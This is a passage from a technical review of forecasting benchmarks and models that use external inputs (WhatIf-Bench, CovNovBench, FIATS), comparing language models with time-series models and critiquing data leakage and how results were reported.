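The number of inputs had no clear effect on Replay tasks but a large effect on Novel tasks. Both language models reached 75 per cent on Novel tasks with one input. With five, they fell to 19 and 15 per cent, below the 27 per cent of t0-gamma, a later model of the t0 family.

The theory of excitation offers an explanation. Every event in a task changes all of the task's inputs at once. Suppose that in a past event, a radiator and a stove were each turned up by one unit, and the room warmed by 3 degrees. The table shows three pairs of radiator and stove effects that fit this event equally well.

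| Effect of radiator, per unit | Effect of stove, per unit | Forecast for the same event | Forecast for radiator 4, stove 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

To forecast a repeat of a past event, a model needs only the event's total effect, which is directly visible in the record. To forecast a new combination of inputs, it needs their separate effects, which it can't work out from one event but can from several events with different combinations. The results are consistent with this. As the number of past events grew from one to 64, Claude Opus 4.8's skill on Novel tasks rose from 24 to 58 per cent and Chronos-2's from 6 to 35 per cent, while most models barely gained on Replay tasks.

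Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. Some of the effects follow a curve or change slope at some point, and a record that stops short of that point doesn't show the change. The developers argue that a model can learn the effects because each moves the target in only one direction, but knowing the direction of an effect isn't enough to determine its size. They deliberately kept tasks with too little information because these occur in practice, and say that a good forecaster should then give a wide range. It would help to know how well the best possible forecaster could do on these tasks.

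#### Comparing the three types of model

The regressions in the table are weak baselines because they predict each value of the target only from the inputs at that moment, ignoring the target's recent values, trend and seasonal pattern. XGBoost is also poorly suited to Novel tasks, because decision trees predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. The linear regression in the heat-pump study, which included past temperatures and past inputs, was much more competitive. So was SLiDE's linear rollout, which performed best under unfamiliar forces.

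The language models' lead is clearer. Over all tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5 per cent for skill, against 64.5 for t0-gamma, the best of the time-series models. This score rewards good probability forecasts, but the language models gave only a single value for each step. On a score for point forecasts, the gap was 14 points. The language models are also far slower. Claude Opus 4.8 took around 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma took 0.04, so the language models would be too slow to be of much use to a controller that compares hundreds of plans every 15 minutes.

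In the benchmark, the target responds only while an event holds the inputs in place, with no delay or lingering effect. A model can therefore score well by learning how large the response is without learning how it builds up and fades, which a control engineer would also want to know. The developers plan to add richer dynamics.

#### Treatments that are new to the record

*CovNovBench* takes a similar approach, testing six pretrained models on 88,476 series from four sources: a simulator of tumour growth under radiotherapy and chemotherapy, flow readings from German rivers, intensive-care records, and a semi-synthetic version of those records. It counts a future value of a numerical input as new if it lies outside the range in that series' history. For example, if a patient has received doses of 1 and 3, a dose of 2 is familiar and a dose of 4 is new. For inputs that name a type of treatment,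 the benchmark distinguishes switching to an untried treatment from starting treatment when the history contains none.

The models' errors were higher with new input values than with familiar ones in 52 of 54 comparisons. In the other two, the model's error stayed level or fell slightly when simulated patients switched treatment. On the river data, where the input is the flow at upstream gauges, each model's error grew as the upstream flow moved further outside its historical range, which is a drawback for flood forecasting.

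Errors increased most in the tumour simulator when a patient received a treatment for the first time, and were 24 to 57 times as large as with familiar treatments. A forecaster cannot learn a treatment's effect from a record in which the treatment never varies, so it would need information from outside the series. The models received the treatment type only as a column of zeros and ones, with nothing to indicate that the ones stood for chemotherapy. The developers therefore suggest supplying records of other patients who had the treatment, or a written description of it.

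### Inputs described in words

Xu and colleagues make a general case for using text as input. A sentence can describe an event, such as a port strike, without a value at every time step or a separate column for that kind of event. Numerical inputs need both, which is cumbersome for rare events and impossible for unforeseen ones.

Their model, FIATS, doesn't contain a language model that writes or reasons. It uses an existing *embedding model*, a network that turns a sentence into a list of a few hundred numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each target series also has a written description, such as a definition of atmospheric pressure, which becomes a list of numbers in the same way. FIATS forecasts in three steps:

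1. It compares the description of a series with each available sentence and gives each sentence a weight for that series.
2. It converts the weighted sentences into a numerical input for the series.
3. It combines this input with a summary of the series' recent past to produce the forecast.

The weights correspond to the matrices B and C combined in the linear equations, since they determine how strongly each input affects each output. Each stretch of the forecast uses the latest sentences issued before that stretch begins.

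Xu and colleagues tested FIATS on four data sets. The next table covers three of them and compares FIATS's mean squared error, on a normalised scale, with that of the best model that used only the series' history.

| Data | What the sentences describe | Horizon | FIATS | Best history-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | Coming changes of frequency | 120 steps | 0.027 | 0.168 |
| Electricity use | Day of the week, public holidays | 4 days | 0.124 | 0.130 |
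| Electricity use | The same | 30 days | 0.190 | 0.203 |
| Weather station, 2014–19 | Weather reports every six hours | 16 hours | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Weather station, 2014–19 | The same | 5 days | 0.281 | 0.430 |

The artificial wave is the easiest case because the sentences state the new frequency and when the change happens. The result shows that the network can turn words into a numerical effect. On the electricity data, the gain is only about 5 per cent, and FIATS was given 12 days of hourly history, from which any model could infer the weekly pattern.

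#### Removing the text

To check that the large gain on the weather data comes from the sentences, Xu and colleagues replaced every sentence with zeros and retrained the network. Its error five days ahead rose to 0.432, about the same as that of PatchTST, a similar network without text. Removing only the descriptions of the series raised the error to 0.356.

They also left the training text intact and changed the text only at test time. With the 16-hour horizon and a smaller embedding model, the error was 0.186 with the correct sentences, 0.615 with random ones and 0.724 with none. PatchTST, which uses no text, had an error of 0.252. A model that has learned to rely on text can therefore have nearly three times the error of one that never used it, if the text is missing at test time. Training on random text avoids this because the model learns to ignore the text.

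In another check, swapping the reports for the second and fourth days of one forecast moved the predicted rain with them. The model responds to the text, but nobody can say whether it responded by the right amount, because the swapped weather never happened.

#### Did the reports exist at the forecast origin?

Xu and colleagues intended their data to be free of leakage, and they say that FIATS may use only known facts, expert predictions or planned events. The weather reports don't meet this standard. They come from the historical pages of a weather website, and a language model reworded them for variety. Each set of reports describes the current weather and the trend over the next six hours. A new set appears every six hours, so a five-day forecast uses about 20 sets, and nearly all of them date from after the forecast origin.

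Xu and colleagues state in an appendix that, to compare models fairly, they assume the inputs can be predicted perfectly. This makes the weather test ex post, so its results are an upper bound on what the text could contribute in practice. A real forecaster would have to use the five-day outlook a weather service issued on the first day, which gets less reliable with each day ahead. Anyone with such an outlook would already have a temperature forecast.

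#### Do the reports describe the targets?

The paper's example report has a sentence about the level of atmospheric pressure and others about temperature, wind and humidity, all of which are among the 21 series to forecast. The paper's analysis also finds that the weights for the pressure series are concentrated on the pressure sentence. Yet the paper names pressure, air density and vapour pressure deficit (a measure of how dry the air is) as series that the reports don't mention directly, and treats the gains on them as evidence that FIATS finds indirect relations.

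The next table shows errors five days ahead for some of the series.

| Series | Does a sentence describe it? | FIATS | Best history-only model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Yes | 0.137 | 0.824 | 83% |
| Relative humidity | Yes | 0.248 | 0.654 | 62% |
| Wind direction | Yes | 0.727 | 1.130 | 36% |
| Temperature | Yes, its trend | 0.189 | 0.292 | 35% |
| Solar radiation | No | 0.183 | 0.297 | 38% |
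| Carbon dioxide | No | 0.260 | 0.262 | 1% |

The two largest gains, 51 per cent for air density and 56 per cent for vapour pressure deficit, are on series whose level the sentences give. Air density depends on pressure and temperature, and vapour pressure deficit on humidity and temperature, so the model doesn't need to discover an indirect relationship to make these gains. In control theory terms, a sentence about the current pressure is a coarse reading of the system's output at a time the forecaster has not reached, rather than an input that acts on the system.

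The solar radiation result is the best evidence for the method, because whether the sky is clear directly affects how much sunlight reaches the ground, and no sentence gives the radiation value. However, the 38 per cent gain is an ex post figure.

A smaller leak affects the electricity data. Xu and colleagues didn't know where the meters were, so they couldn't look up public holidays. Instead, they marked a day as a holiday when electricity use in one of the target series fell below a threshold. For a day within the forecast horizon, that label depends on a value that isn't known when the forecast is made. Holiday labels from a real calendar would avoid this leak.

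Xu and colleagues examined Time-MMD, a collection that pairs numerical series with reports and search results, and found a report that contained the price to be forecast. In one file, more than 80 per cent of the entries were statements by a language model that it had found nothing relevant. FIATS still beat the collection's published results on several subjects, but these flaws make that hard to interpret.

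#### Game updates

The inputs in the fourth data set come closest to being decisions that someone controls. It contains the daily number of players for 89 computer games, with the developers' update announcements as text. FIATS used 60 days of data to forecast the next 14. A developer knows which updates are coming and can legitimately use them as future inputs, but an outsider would usually learn of them later.

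Xu and colleagues report that FIATS improved on PatchTST by an average of 12.6 per cent and was the most accurate model on 59.6 per cent of the games. The average is too favourable to FIATS because it uses whichever of three versions of FIATS had the lowest test error on each game, and counts games on which PatchTST won as zero improvement instead of a negative one.

The 59.6 per cent figure comes from a version trained on all the games at once. When trained on each game separately, FIATS had a lower error than PatchTST on 43 of the 89 games, about what chance would give. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from joint training, in which the text lets the network tell the games apart and share what it learns between them. This is useful for new games with little history, but it is much less clear that the network learned how a particular update affects the number of players.

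#### Language models as forecasters

Xu and colleagues chose not to use a language model partly because earlier attempts to forecast with one were slow, unstable and limited to short series. *WhatIf-Bench* weakens the last two objections, since its records run to about 8,000 steps and language models had the best scores. It doesn't test how well these models use events described in words, because every event in the benchmark is a set of numerical values. *WhatIf-Bench* mentions scenarios posed in ordinary language as a possible extension. Testing them would require announcements with reliable dates and known effects to compare the forecasts with.
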